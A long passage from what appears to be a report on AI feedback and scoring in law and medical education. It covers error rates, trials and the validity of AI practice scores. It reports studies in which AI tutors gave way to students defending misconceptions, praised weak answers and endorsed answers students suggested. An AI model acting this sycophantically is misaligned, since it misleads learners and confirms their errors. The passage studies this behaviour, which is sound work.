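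Now suppose the tool does correct the student, and the student replies, "But my lecture notes say a price tag is an offer." The tool apologises and agrees that the tag can be treated as an offer here. The student is now more confident in the original mistake. The table shows other ways the feedback could go wrong.

| Fault | What the tool does | Likely effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| False correction | It marks a classmate's correct answer, that there is no contract, as wrong. | The classmate may give up a correct belief. |
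| Unearned praise | It calls the wrong answer "clear and well reasoned" and suggests citing a case. | The student polishes an answer that needs replacing. |
| Right verdict, wrong reason | It explains that there is no contract because nobody put anything in writing. | The student gets the next question wrong, because most contracts do not need writing. |
| Too complete a comment | It supplies a full model answer with the rule, the cases and the conclusion. | The student has nothing left to work out. |

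### How often the comments are wrong

Herklotz and colleagues measured errors in AI feedback in a setting that should have favoured the AI. In January 2024, 70 students at the University of Munich took a mock examination in introductory statistics on a platform that used GPT-4 to comment on each answer. GPT-4 had the lecturers' solutions and scoring guidelines. Two of the researchers, one of whom marks the real examination, then checked the comments.

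Of the 2,389 comments, 167 (7%) contained errors. Most of the errors were in comments on wrong answers. About 11% of those comments contained an error, compared with under 3% of comments on correct answers. Students who answered incorrectly, and so most needed an explanation, were therefore more likely to get a faulty one.

Some errors were easy to spot. Ten students correctly answered that people spend 0.3021 euros more on holidays for each extra euro of income, but GPT-4 marked them wrong because the lecturer's solution gave 30 cents. Other errors were harder to spot, and Herklotz and colleagues call these "silent". In one question, a variable recorded only whether a household had any children, but 30 comments treated it as the number of children. A first-year student could easily believe such an explanation, and 93% of those surveyed rated the comments useful.

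The errors were also concentrated. Two of the 38 tasks accounted for at least 64 of the faulty comments, and 13 had none. A lecturer who tested a few answers to each task beforehand could have caught many of the errors. A student using a general chatbot has no lecturer to do this and usually no official solution to give the model.

*The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026) also found false corrections among the comments that students had voted "poor". Twelve comments reported a fault in code that followed the course's own examples, and another four named the wrong fault and missed the real one.

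When a tool wrongly corrects an answer, a student who knows the subject has reason to object. Students are less likely to notice when a tool accepts a wrong answer, because they seldom question being told they are right. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites research by Li and colleagues, who found that accepting wrong answers is particularly harmful for that reason.

### Praise for weak answers

*Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) compared AI comments with teachers' comments on 3,041 answers to computer science questions at a Spanish university. Three low-cost models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google wrote the AI comments using the question, the student's answer and the teacher's ideal answer. The table covers the weakest answers, which teachers marked 0 to 2 out of 10.

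| Comments on the weakest answers that contained | Teachers | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 22.6% | 47–57% |
| A misconception pointed out | 31.5% | 5–7% |
| A suggestion for improvement | 3.3% | 60–77% |

The models mostly listed what an answer had left out. This helps a student who forgot a point, but not one who misunderstood it. In the price tag problem, such a comment might be "you do not mention invitations to treat" (the legal term for a display like the shop's), when the student has misunderstood what an offer is. The models also gave separate scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology, but these rose and fell together so closely that students could learn little from them about where they were weak.

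The models did much better than the teachers at suggesting what to do next. Some of their praise may have been deserved, since an answer worth two marks has something right in it. Zhao and colleagues identified praise and misconceptions by searching for words such as "correctly" and "confus", so the percentages are approximate. Better models might diagnose mistakes more often. But the teachers in this study pointed out misconceptions much more often than the models did, and a student who isn't told about a misconception has no reason to correct it.

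The same fault appears in a small example from law. In the Polish study, GPT-4o gave high marks to AI-written judgments that had failed an official examination. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's comments dealt more with surface features than with the legal substance.

### Giving way to a student who objects

AI models trained on people's preferences tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested AI tutors for this in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*. They wrote conversations in which a simulated student states a misconception, the tutor responds, and the student then presses the tutor to agree by appealing to lecture notes, asking not to be told they are wrong, or defending the mistake with advanced jargon. The test used 252 misconceptions in six subjects, including biology, chemistry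 and economics.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave way in about 14% of conversations, meaning that their last reply endorsed or seriously blurred the misconception. GPT-5.2 gave way most often when the student asked to be spared (18.1%) and least often when the student used jargon (7.7%). The reverse was true of Claude, which gave way most often to jargon (17.9%) and least often when the student asked to be spared (8.9%).

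The true rate may be higher. The same two models also judged the replies, and GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed the cases in which the judges disagreed and almost always sided with the stricter one. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found that ten had given way too. If that small sample is typical, the true rate is above 20%.

Some deference is reasonable, because a teacher may define a term differently from most textbooks and a blunt correction can discourage a student. Kasneci and Kasneci accept this and did not count a reply as a failure for being gentle or cautious. Their students were artificial and pressed the tutor every time, so the figures do not show how often such failures occur in ordinary study. The conversations also covered no professional subjects.

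A student can influence a model's answer just by suggesting one. *Check My Work?* (2025) found that GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, became up to 15% more accurate when the student mentioned the right answer, and less accurate when the student mentioned a wrong one. The larger GPT-4.1 switched to the student's suggestion on 6% of questions. A student who asks "It's B, isn't it?" may therefore get a less independent check than one who asks for the model's answer and compares it with their own.

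### Explanations that leave nothing to do

AI feedback can be accurate and still give away too much of the answer. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI feedback is often too direct and reveals answers too early. Using another model to check the comments may not help. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) found that, compared with learners, models tend to overrate comments that contain every step or all the information needed to reach the answer.

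In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) tested how much explanation helps. They recruited 400 American adults who could not write an equation for the length of a fence around a field, and gave them three practice problems. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also saw a standard explanation, and a third saw that explanation plus an AI account of their own mistake. In the fourth group, an AI tutor withheld the answer and asked smaller questions until the person corrected the equation or used up six replies. The AI feedback came from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

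The personal explanations did not produce better results than the standard one, and neither clearly beat showing only the correct equation. People who had to correct their own mistakes scored 9 percentage points higher than the two explanation groups on new problems like those they had practised. They resolved 64% of their errors with the tutor's help. They also found the session less frustrating, although it took them about 13 minutes instead of 7.

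Asher and colleagues had predicted that the questioning would not improve learning. The gain they found only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and there was no advantage on two other problems that went beyond the practised skills. The test came straight after practice, and the extra six minutes of work could explain some of the gain. A fence equation is also much simpler than a differential diagnosis. The clearest lesson is that people learned no more from the AI comments even though these were tailored to each person's own mistake, which is one of the main attractions of AI feedback.

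### What studies in medical schools have measured

*Applications and Outcomes of Large‑Language‑Model‑Generated Feedback in Undergraduate Medical Education* (Kıyak, İş-Kara and Emekli, 2026) reviewed 42 studies published by September 2025. Nearly all used OpenAI's models, mainly to comment on simulated consultations and written answers.

| What the study measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| No data from students | 22 |
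| Students' reactions | 10 |
| Learning | 10 |
| Behaviour with real patients, or effects on patients | 0 |

Only eight of the studies that Kıyak and colleagues reviewed were randomised trials. In the short term, AI feedback often worked about as well as expert feedback, although its accuracy varied. Kıyak and colleagues did not assess the studies' risk of bias, so their review describes what researchers have tried but does not estimate how well it works. They recommend supervised use where little is at stake.

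### A practice examination for a thousand biology students

One of the largest trials took place outside medicine, in a first-year biology course with 1,002 students at the University of California, Davis, some of whom were preparing for medical school. In *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams*, Ahmad, Ravi and colleagues (2025) gave the class practice examinations a week before each of three real ones. Students had to explain every answer and rate their confidence in it. After they finished, the system showed them one of four kinds of feedback on each question, varying the kind from question to question. The researchers then looked at how consenting students did on related questions in the real examination.

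| Feedback on the practice question | Related examination questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 73.0% |
| Right or wrong, plus a link to the textbook | 73.9% |
| Right or wrong, plus comments from GPT-4o | 74.5% |
| All of these | 72.6% |

The differences were not statistically significant. GPT-4o worked from summaries the instructor had checked and the student's explanation and confidence rating, so this was a much more careful use of AI than just pasting in a question. Among the weakest fifth of students, receiving both AI comments and textbook links was associated with a gain of about one question in twenty, but this could also have been due to chance (p = 0.067).

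Ahmad and colleagues conclude that having to explain and rate each answer mattered more than the feedback. Their interviews partly support this. One student described feeling sure of an answer and then realising, "I don't actually have a reason to think that." Another later began writing out full justifications and asking ChatGPT to criticise them. But others found the requirement exhausting or typed filler to get past it.

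The trial cannot confirm that the reflection improved scores, because every student had to do it. More confident students did better in the examination, but this was probably because they knew more. The randomised part of the trial supports only the narrower conclusion that AI comments made little detectable difference to examination scores once students had attempted a question, explained their answer and learned whether it was right.

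### Two trials in which students did better

*AI-Standardized Clinical Examination Training on OSCE Performance* (Lavigne, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the better trials in medical education. Between November 2023 and January 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 247 medical students in France to standard training or to training with DocSimulator, a platform on which GPT-4 plays patients and assesses the student. After two and a half months, the students took an OSCE that faculty scored. The median score was 11.4 with the platform and 10.7 without it (p = 0.02). About 1% of the platform group missed the examination, compared with 5% of the standard-training group. In a survey, students who had used the platform also reported less stress before the examination.

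Because human examiners scored the students after months of training, this trial is stronger evidence of benefit than a test taken with AI still available. The gain was modest, with a confidence interval from 0 to 1.2 points. Students with the platform could rehearse consultations as well as read comments, so extra practice alone might have produced the improvement. That hardly matters to a medical school deciding whether to buy the platform, but it leaves open whether the AI comments themselves help. The study at Karolinska Institutet by Borg and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the comments, but it was not randomised.

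The benefits look larger in a nursing trial, but the evidence for learning is weaker. In *Effects of ChatGPT-generated immediate feedback integrated into VR-based OSCEs*, Dai, Gong and Ma (2026) had 65 final-year nursing students in China complete two virtual-reality stations a week apart, one on pain after surgery and the other on sudden chest pain. A GPT-4 model gave short prompts during pauses in one of the stations, with the order randomised. For example, it suggested asking more about the symptoms before deciding how urgent the case was.

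Students scored 81.9 out of 100 for communication with the prompts and 78.6 without them. With the prompts, they also made more of the key decisions correctly (86.7% compared with 82.8%) and finished about 47 seconds sooner. The examiners did not know which students had the prompts.

In the trial by Dai and colleagues, students received the prompts while examiners were scoring them, and could change course in response. A prompt to ask more about chest pain can earn a mark directly, just as a hint during a written test can. The trial also compared the prompts with no feedback, rather than with comments from a teacher. If the prompts had taught a lasting skill, students who had them in the first week should have kept some of the benefit without them in the second. The researchers found no significant effect of order, although the trial was probably too small to rule out a modest one. The paper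 also gives conflicting figures for the share of students who had used virtual reality before, with 43% in the text and 28% in a table.

Outside the professions, *StudentBench* (2026) reports that AI and human tutoring led to equivalent gains on the GRE, a graduate admissions test. This comparison is more demanding than the nursing trial's because the alternative was a human tutor.

### Why experts' preferences are not evidence of learning

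In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026), sixteen American professors of contract law wrote 40 questions of the kind students ask and answered some of one another's. They then compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the AI answer in about 75% of 2,918 comparisons. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers and 12.1% of professors' answers as harmful to learning.

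*The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"*, a blog post about the full paper, reports that the AI answers came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and from NotebookLM, which had access to the casebook. Both also won most comparisons on hypothetical cases and policy, where there is often no single right answer. Length, structure and polish explained only part of the preference for AI answers. Individual professors won between 3% and about half of their comparisons with AI.

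The professors answered briefly and mostly without looking anything up, as they might in office hours. A professor with an hour and a library would be harder for the AI to match. But students often get quick answers like these, and on this evidence the AI's answer will usually be at least as good.

The study did not test whether students learn more from the preferred answers. The professors could recognise a good explanation because they already understood contract law. A student may find the same explanation clear and still be unable to apply it. A professor might also hold back a complete answer so that the student has to reason, and such a reply would probably lose in a comparison of finished answers. In the experiment by Asher and colleagues, the groups that received explanations or tutoring rated their feedback as more helpful than the group that saw only the correct equation did, but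 they did not reliably learn more.

Studies of AI comments in medicine have similar limits. In *AI-Generated Versus Human Supervisor Feedback on Medical Students' Clinical Clerkship Logs*, Kondo, Donkers and colleagues (2026) had doctors and students rate comments on 161 weekly logs from hospital placements in Japan. The raters scored GPT-4o's comments as much clearer about criteria and next steps than supervisors' comments, and the accuracy ratings did not differ significantly. But GPT-4o's prompt contained the raters' criteria, which the busy supervisors had never seen. The supervisors drew on experience with patients, which a model reading a log does not have.

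*Quality of Narrative Feedback Generated by a Large Language Model* (Fruitman, Severin and colleagues, 2026) reports a neurology pilot in which four students, all co-investigators, each worked through the same five practice cases. GPT-4o commented on the 20 transcripts using a list of the key points for each case, and a reviewer found no medical errors in its comments. The result suggests a good answer guide can keep comments accurate, but 20 transcripts are too few to detect an error rate like the 7% in Munich.

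### Trusting AI too much or too little

Overtrust means relying on advice more than its accuracy justifies. One form is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice over one's own judgement or other evidence. Learners are especially at risk because they use feedback where they are unsure.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* tested how seeing an AI's decision affects the interpretation of radiography images. The AI was an image-reading system, not a chatbot. Participants interpreted an image, saw the AI's decision and could then change their answer. Students' accuracy rose by 13.0 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 points when it was wrong. That fall was about twice the fall for all participants together. Overall, students' accuracy rose by 4.4 points, so they had some reason to follow the AI. However, a student who changes an answer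 without knowing why has learned little about reading images.

Kıyak and colleagues describe one study in which AI errors influenced students' decisions even though the students had discussed the cases with classmates. Training may not be enough either. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites Waldock and colleagues, who found that medical students identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy after specific training.

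The opposite mistake is to dismiss good advice because it comes from a machine. In three of the "poor" votes in the programming study, the comment was correct and the student later used it in a working solution. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence, Peer, and Instructor Feedback Across Scientific Communication Assignments* asked 49 biology students why they had rejected AI suggestions. The most common reason was a conflict with other feedback (55%), followed by inaccuracy and lack of clarity (37% each). These can be good reasons, but when two comments conflict, the AI one may be right. In *Classroom Integration of AI-Simulated Patients and Automated Feedback in Doctoral Psychotherapy Training*, nine trainees rated classmates' comments as more helpful than an AI system's, but the study did not test which comments improved their work more.

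Many students don't ask an AI tutor for help. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 American middle schools. Pupils used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. A tool that gives feedback after every attempt avoids this problem, but students still have to act on the feedback.

Trust also varies widely within a single class. In *Medical students' perceptions of AI-based feedback and feedforward on communication skills*, students rated the trustworthiness of the AI's feedback from 2 to 6 on a six-point scale. The right amount of trust depends on the comment, and a beginner may not know enough to tell a good comment from a bad one. The law student with the price tag can at least check whether it is described as an offer in the lecture notes.

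## What an AI practice score is evidence of

A practice score is harder for a student to check than a comment. Suppose a practice tool gives a medical student 85% for taking a history from a virtual patient with chest pain. She cannot look up whether she earned it, whether she would do as well with other patients, or whether she can now stop practising interviews and revise pharmacology.

### Validity and reliability

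Validity is how far evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. The psychologist Samuel Messick wrote in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is "not a property of the test or assessment as such" but of what the scores mean. The 85% may be good evidence that the student remembers the standard questions but weak evidence that she can calm a frightened patient.

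Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, use a medical example to show that evidence can support one use of a test but not another. The blood test for prostate-specific antigen gives consistent results that are strongly linked with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because the result is often high in men without cancer and leads to needless biopsies, but it is still useful for monitoring men after treatment.

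For the same reason, a supplier who calls a practice tool "validated" has said very little. Cook and Hatala point out that the word means only that someone collected evidence, which may have been unfavourable or come from a different kind of student. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* similarly points out that evidence that an examination shows which students should pass a paediatrics placement does not justify using it to license paediatricians.

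A score is reliable if the student would get much the same result from another marker, on another case or on another day. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, had an AI marker score each of 93 practice interviews ten times, and the totals typically varied by about 1%. But reliable scores can still mislead, because a marker that wrongly gives credit for a question the student never asked could do so all ten times. Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, note that developers can usually set a model to return the same output for the same input, so consistency across repeated markings of the same work is easy to achieve.

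Poor reliability limits validity. If a student's score varies widely from one case to the next, a single score can't support a firm conclusion about her.

### Measuring too little and measuring the wrong thing

Messick described two main threats to the meaning of a score. One is construct under-representation, which occurs when an assessment leaves out important parts of what it should measure. For example, a student who types questions to a virtual patient never has to notice when a patient winces or looks away, so a score of "history-taking: 85%" from that tool covers only part of history-taking.

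Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores differ for reasons unrelated to what the assessment should measure. It can make a task too hard or too easy. In a timed interview with a virtual patient, a slow typist asks fewer questions and loses marks, while a student who has already done the same case gains marks by remembering the diagnosis. The same score can also miss part of what the assessment should measure, as when a typed interview rewards fast typing and leaves out listening.

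What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct the test is meant to measure. Some AI markers deduct marks for informal language in essays. That is a flaw if the essay should measure knowledge of contract law, but it may be fair if the task is a letter to a client. Messick called the question of what is irrelevant "tricky and contentious". A teacher has to settle it before anyone can say whether a marker is biased towards polished writing or is measuring it correctly.

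### From one interview to a decision

The measurement theorist Michael Kane divided the reasoning from a performance to a decision into four inferences, which Cook and Hatala explain for medical teachers. Scoring goes from what the student did to a score. Generalisation goes from that score to how they would do across all similar test tasks. Extrapolation goes from test tasks to real work, and implication from there to a decision. Each inference needs its own evidence, and plenty of evidence for one does not make up for a gap in another.

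Suppose the student's 85% means that the tool credited her with 34 of 40 checklist items. The scoring is sound only if the virtual patient's replies were consistent with the case file and the AI marker read the transcript correctly. A teacher can check both by comparing the replies with the file and marking a sample of transcripts without seeing the AI's scores.

*Development and Prospective Validation of CPX-MATE* reports a test of both parts with 60 senior medical students in South Korea between November 2025 and January 2026. The students talked aloud to a virtual patient with acute pancreatitis. When the patient ran on a full-capacity speech model, 1.77% of the exchanges contained an error. With a cheaper model, which cost 12 cents a session instead of 78, the figure was 9.43%, mainly because the patient more often strayed from the question or gave information the student had not asked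 for. If a virtual patient volunteers that his father died of a heart attack, a careless marker may credit the student with asking about family history. Hints during the interview also make the score overstate what the student can do alone.

Generalisation is a problem because she has done only one case. *It does not have to be either or!*, which applies Kane's framework to OSCEs, explains that a test needs several stations that represent the whole domain. Suppose she then interviews virtual patients with a cough, a fever, a headache, abdominal pain and back pain, and scores 62%, 74%, 58%, 80% and 67%. Her average over all six cases, including the chest pain case, is 71%. The 85% was correct for that one interview but a poor estimate of how well she interviews patients in general. She would not have learned this if the AI had marked the chest pain interview ten more times. A student who picks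 her own cases may never find out, because she can keep choosing complaints she knows.

Even an average of 85% over twenty cases measures only how a student interviews virtual patients. Real patients mishear, interrupt, cry and understate how much they drink. To support using practice scores to predict performance with real patients, researchers need to compare the scores with how the same students do with people, as judged by someone who has not seen the scores. A rise in average examination scores after a school introduces a tool cannot replace this comparison. Hicke, Sewell and colleagues (2026), in *MedSimAI*, report that average OSCE history-taking scores rose from 82.8 to 88.8 at one medical school that used their virtual patients, while a pilot at another school found no significant change. The rise suggests that practice may have helped at the first school, but it does not show that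 the students with high practice scores were the ones who did well in the OSCE.

The last inference is the decision to stop practising interviews. This could be a mistake even if every earlier inference is sound. The six items she missed might include allergies, or another hour of interviews might gain her more marks than an hour of pharmacology. The best evidence would come from comparing students who act on such scores with similar students who never see them. *Using Kane's validity framework to examine the implications of feedback* (Hodwitz, Rambihar and colleagues, 2025) describes evidence on what follows from an assessment as arguably the most important kind, but one that researchers seldom collect.

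### Practice scores and an OSCE in Shantou

One large study has tested whether scores from ordinary practice with an AI virtual patient are associated with marks in a separate examination. In *Association of Preexamination AI Virtual-Patient Trainer Scores*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed 473 of the 480 eligible second-year students at Shantou University Medical College in southern China. In May and June 2026, the students' first history-taking course required them to interview six virtual patients, each with a different complaint (cough, fever, frequent urination, chest pain, headache or abdominal pain). V4-flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, played the patients, and another DeepSeek model, V3.2, marked the interviews.

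At the end of the course, each student spent 20 minutes interviewing an actor at one OSCE station while one examiner marked. The examiners could not see the practice scores. Each station used one of four cases, and none of their diagnoses had appeared in the practice cases. The examiner gave up to 70 points for the content of the history and up to 30 for communication and overall performance.

The correlation between students' average practice scores and their OSCE scores was 0.388. The quarter of students with the lowest practice scores averaged 77.9 in the OSCE, and the quarter with the highest averaged 84.8. This difference is real, but practice scores are much less useful for comparing individual students. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of this size means that the student with the higher practice score in a randomly chosen pair also does better in the OSCE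 about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Zhang and colleagues tested in two ways whether the relationship existed only because some students had practised the complaint they then met in the examination. No practice case involved back or flank pain, yet the correlation was 0.370 among the 108 students who got that station. For 339 students at the other stations, the researchers averaged the practice scores without the case that matched the examination complaint. The correlation was 0.398, compared with 0.370 when they included that case.

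So the result did not depend on the matching case, although this second test is weaker than it looks because the shortened average correlated at 0.917 with the full one. The score on the matching case alone correlated at only 0.174 with the OSCE. An average over several interviews was a better guide to the OSCE score than a single interview about the same complaint, as one would expect if a single score generalises poorly.

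The researchers also tested whether practice scores improve predictions based on marks a school already has. They used each student's marks from a written and a practical exam in an earlier course on physical examination. They repeatedly built a prediction formula from four-fifths of the students and tested it on the remaining fifth. The formula explained 14.1% of the variance in OSCE scores using the two earlier marks alone, and 23.6% when the practice score was added. Adding the number of interviews and the number of different cases did not improve the predictions, but most students had done about six interviews, so there was little variation to learn from.

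The formula that used all these measures left more than three-quarters of the variance in OSCE scores unexplained. Its predictions were wrong by 4.7 points on average, when the standard deviation of the scores was only 6.7.

The single station is part of the reason. Average marks ranged from 77.1 on the cough case to 84.1 on the chest pain case, and the case a student happened to get explained about 17% of the variance, roughly as much as the practice score did by itself. Because no student did a second station, the study cannot show how a student would have done with another patient, or whether practice scores predict history-taking in general better or worse than they predict one interview.

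The single examiner leaves a similar gap. Twelve examiners took part, but the records do not show who marked whom, so the researchers could not separate strict examiners from weak students. Random marking errors would make the true relationship stronger than the observed one. The standard formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of practice score × reliability of OSCE score)

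If the reliabilities were 0.8 and 0.5, for example, an observed correlation of 0.388 would imply a true correlation of about 0.61. Zhang and colleagues did not make this correction because they could not estimate the reliabilities. Systematic differences between examiners or sessions could also have raised or lowered the correlation.

The study did not measure general ability, motivation, or how well students took histories before the course. Able and conscientious students tend to do well at most things, including virtual patients and OSCEs. Adjusting for the two earlier examinations reduced the OSCE difference associated with one standard deviation of practice score from 2.80 to 2.15 points, and a better measure of ability might have reduced it further. A teacher looking for students who may struggle can still use a score that partly reflects general ability, but the study gives no evidence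 that raising a student's practice score will raise her OSCE score.

The practice score also correlated about twice as strongly with the marks for content as with those for communication. This is consistent with a marker that mostly checks which questions students asked. But many students scored near the maximum for communication, which by itself lowers a correlation, so the difference is weaker evidence than it seems.

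The examination ran for five days, so later students had more time to practise and may have heard about the cases. Counting only practice from before the first day lowered the correlation from 0.385 to 0.346. Several of the researchers had developed or deployed the tool. The research team asks for independent studies elsewhere before anyone uses the tool's scores in practice, and says the results do not support decisions about progression.

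### Agreement between AI and human markers

Most research on AI scores tests only the first of Kane's inferences, by comparing the AI's marks with a teacher's. In law, *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) did this with final examinations in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations at leading American law schools. Nagl adds that the study covered 205 scripts and used GPT-5. In medicine, *Comparing Scoring Consistency of Large Language Models with Faculty for Formative Assessments* (Sreedhar, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested the much older ChatGPT 3.5 against teachers on 111 students' assignments in appraising research. The table lists both studies' results alongside those for the medical interview tools described above.

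| Work marked | AI marker | Agreement with human markers |
|---|---|---|
| Law finals, United States | GPT-5 with the professor's rubric | Correlation of 0.78 to 0.93 |
| The same law finals | GPT-5 without the rubric | Correlation of 0.66 to 0.80 |
| Practice interviews, Shantou (2024) | DeepSeek-V2.5 with detailed instructions and automatic checks | Intraclass correlation above 0.92 |
| Clinical interviews, South Korea | A language model with a 45-item checklist | 0.916 with a professor, 0.916 with a resident doctor |
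| Practice interviews, MedSimAI | A language model with a standard interview rating scale | 87% correct on whether students reached the proficient level |
| Research appraisal assignments, United States | ChatGPT 3.5 | 67% of scores identical |

The rows use different measures, so they can't be ranked against one another. An intraclass correlation shows how closely two sets of scores match, and the Korean figure shows agreement on checklist items after allowing for chance. On both measures, 1 means perfect agreement.

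The best results depend on material that students revising alone seldom have. In law, GPT-5 agreed more closely with professors when it had their rubrics. In Shantou, when Liu, Shi and colleagues gave the same model only a minimal prompt, the intraclass correlations on the two harder cases were 0.41 and 0.50, compared with 0.92 and 0.97 with the full instructions and checks. A student who pastes an essay or a transcript into a chatbot and asks for a mark is giving it something much closer to the minimal prompt.

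One model's agreement with human markers may not carry over to the next model. Nagl describes a German study in which a sample solution and a marking scheme raised GPT-5's agreement with human markers but lowered GPT-5.1's.

Human markers are an uncertain standard. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 American law professors graded the same essays, and the reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58. In a German mock examination, 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 scripts, and the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. Eric Posner, one of the researchers behind *Grading Machines*, says in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that every examination probably has "a distribution of reasonable grades". When an AI marker and a professor disagree, the professor may be wrong. Cope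 and colleagues therefore suggest using AI to check professors' grades as well as to give feedback on practice examinations.

A high correlation also does not show whether the marks are at the right level. Nagl points out that a perfect correlation is possible even if every grade is three points too high. Such an error does no harm if a teacher only wants to rank the scripts, but it could badly mislead a student who wants to know whether she would pass. On German case solutions, one AI marker's grades had a correlation of 0.76 with the average grade from three human reviewers. Agreement on which solutions passed was lower, at 0.60 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement.

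### Shared blind spots

A professor and an AI can agree closely on essay marks because they make the same mistake. Suppose that half of the variance in each one's marks comes from the quality of the legal reasoning, 40% from a polished style that both reward, and 10% from each marker's own random errors. If these are all independent of one another, the correlation between the two sets of marks is 0.90, but the correlation between either set and the quality of the reasoning is only √0.5, or about 0.71. A researcher who saw only the 0.90 would overestimate how well the AI marks legal reasoning.

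A shared rubric can have the same effect. If a checklist for chest pain has no item on blood-thinning medicines, the teacher and the model will both give full marks to a student who never asks about them. Both also miss anything a transcript leaves out, such as a bored tone of voice.

AI markers can also share a blind spot with one another. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave three trained examiners and 26 AI models the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar examination, with the same questions, official answers and grading rules. On ten of the answers, the human examiners agreed with one another about as much as the AI markers did.

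The disagreement came from a question on company law. In three answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the code that decides the point, and the official rules do not cover this omission. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 marked in or near the majority's range, and none consistently marked like the third examiner. Larger and more expensive models were no different.

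Akarajaradwong and colleagues treat both readings of the rules as legitimate. But a candidate who practised with several of these models would probably get about 7 from each and take that as confirmation, with no warning that an examiner might give her 1. This is more likely because developers usually choose the AI marker that agrees best with a panel of examiners, and would therefore reject one that marked like the minority. Three answers and three examiners are too few to show how often such disputes arise.

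If markers overlook the same faults, more comparisons between them will not reveal the problem. Debelak and Ziegler recommend also changing the work in ways that should have a known effect on the mark. A few typing errors should hardly change an essay's mark for quality, but serious damage to its structure should lower it. A law teacher could do the same by reversing a key legal rule in a well-written answer. If the AI still gives the answer a high mark, its agreement with human markers on ordinary scripts is weak evidence that its marks are valid.

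### How much proof a practice score needs

Cook and Hatala write that assessments with a greater effect on people's lives need more and better evidence. On this view, practice scores need less. A wrong practice score may waste a student's evening, whereas a wrong licensing decision can end a career or put patients at risk. Schools could also offer very few practice cases if each one required a study like Shantou's.

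Hodwitz and colleagues worked this way when they developed a tool for scoring heart ultrasound on a simulator. They tried it in 2017 with 14 cardiology trainees and four human raters, without AI. Because the scores were for learning, they focused on whether the scores and comments were accurate and whether trainees used them. They interviewed the trainees about this two weeks later. They gave less attention to generalisation and extrapolation.

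The opposing view is that a misleading practice score sends students to study the wrong things, so its effect on learning is part of its validity. Messick counted the consequences of using a score as evidence about what it means. Some measurement theorists prefer a narrower, technical definition of validity, but Shepard (2016) argues that research should test validity for particular uses. Practice scores are used to guide study, so if the 85% persuades a student to neglect interviewing while she is still bad at it, the score has failed in its purpose. Practice scores also get less checking than examination results, and a student may act on one the same evening.

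Messick counted harm against a score's validity only when it came from measuring too little or measuring the wrong thing. If a student gives up after an accurate score of 40%, that harm does not count against validity. Harm from a score of 85% would count if the student got it because the virtual patient revealed half the answers unprompted.

Low stakes justify accepting more uncertainty, but they do not change which inferences a student relies on. If the tool lists six questions she forgot to ask and she practises those, she relies mainly on the scoring. If she takes a score of 85% to mean that she is good at interviewing, she also relies on generalisation and extrapolation, even though nobody else will see the score. A tool that only lists missed questions therefore needs less evidence than one that tells students they are ready for an OSCE.

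High scores probably need more scrutiny than low ones. A student with a wrongly low score is likely to practise more and may discover the mistake. If her score is wrongly high, she has a reason to stop practising, and if she does, nothing corrects the error until the examination. Zhang and colleagues suggest using persistently low scores to alert teachers, who would watch or talk to the student before deciding anything. They have not tested this or chosen a cut-off, so nobody knows how many struggling students it would miss.

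The case for a lower standard of evidence no longer holds once a score is used to make a decision about a student. In May 2026 the ABA Journal quoted a speaker who could imagine telling law students to take a chatbot's test in the third week and send in proof that they passed before continuing the course. They could retake it as often as they liked and protest if they thought the AI had treated them unfairly. The same chatbot and questions would then be a summative assessment, and the evidence would have to support a decision about who may continue.

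## What final and licensing examinations measure once candidates train and work with AI

Patients, clients and employers rely on final and licensing examinations to show who is fit to practise. Much of the evidence for trusting these examinations comes from candidates who trained without AI and then worked without it. But candidates can now use AI to get unlimited practice on whatever an examination usually covers, and those who pass will do much of their work with AI tools that the examination forbids.

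### How practice can raise a score more than competence

In *Measuring Up* (2008), Daniel Koretz gives the example of an employer who wants interns with large vocabularies and tests applicants on 40 words. Those words matter only as a sample of the thousands an applicant might know. If someone teaches every applicant all 40 on the way in, nearly everyone gets a high score. Although there is nothing wrong with the test, the scores no longer show who has the larger vocabulary.

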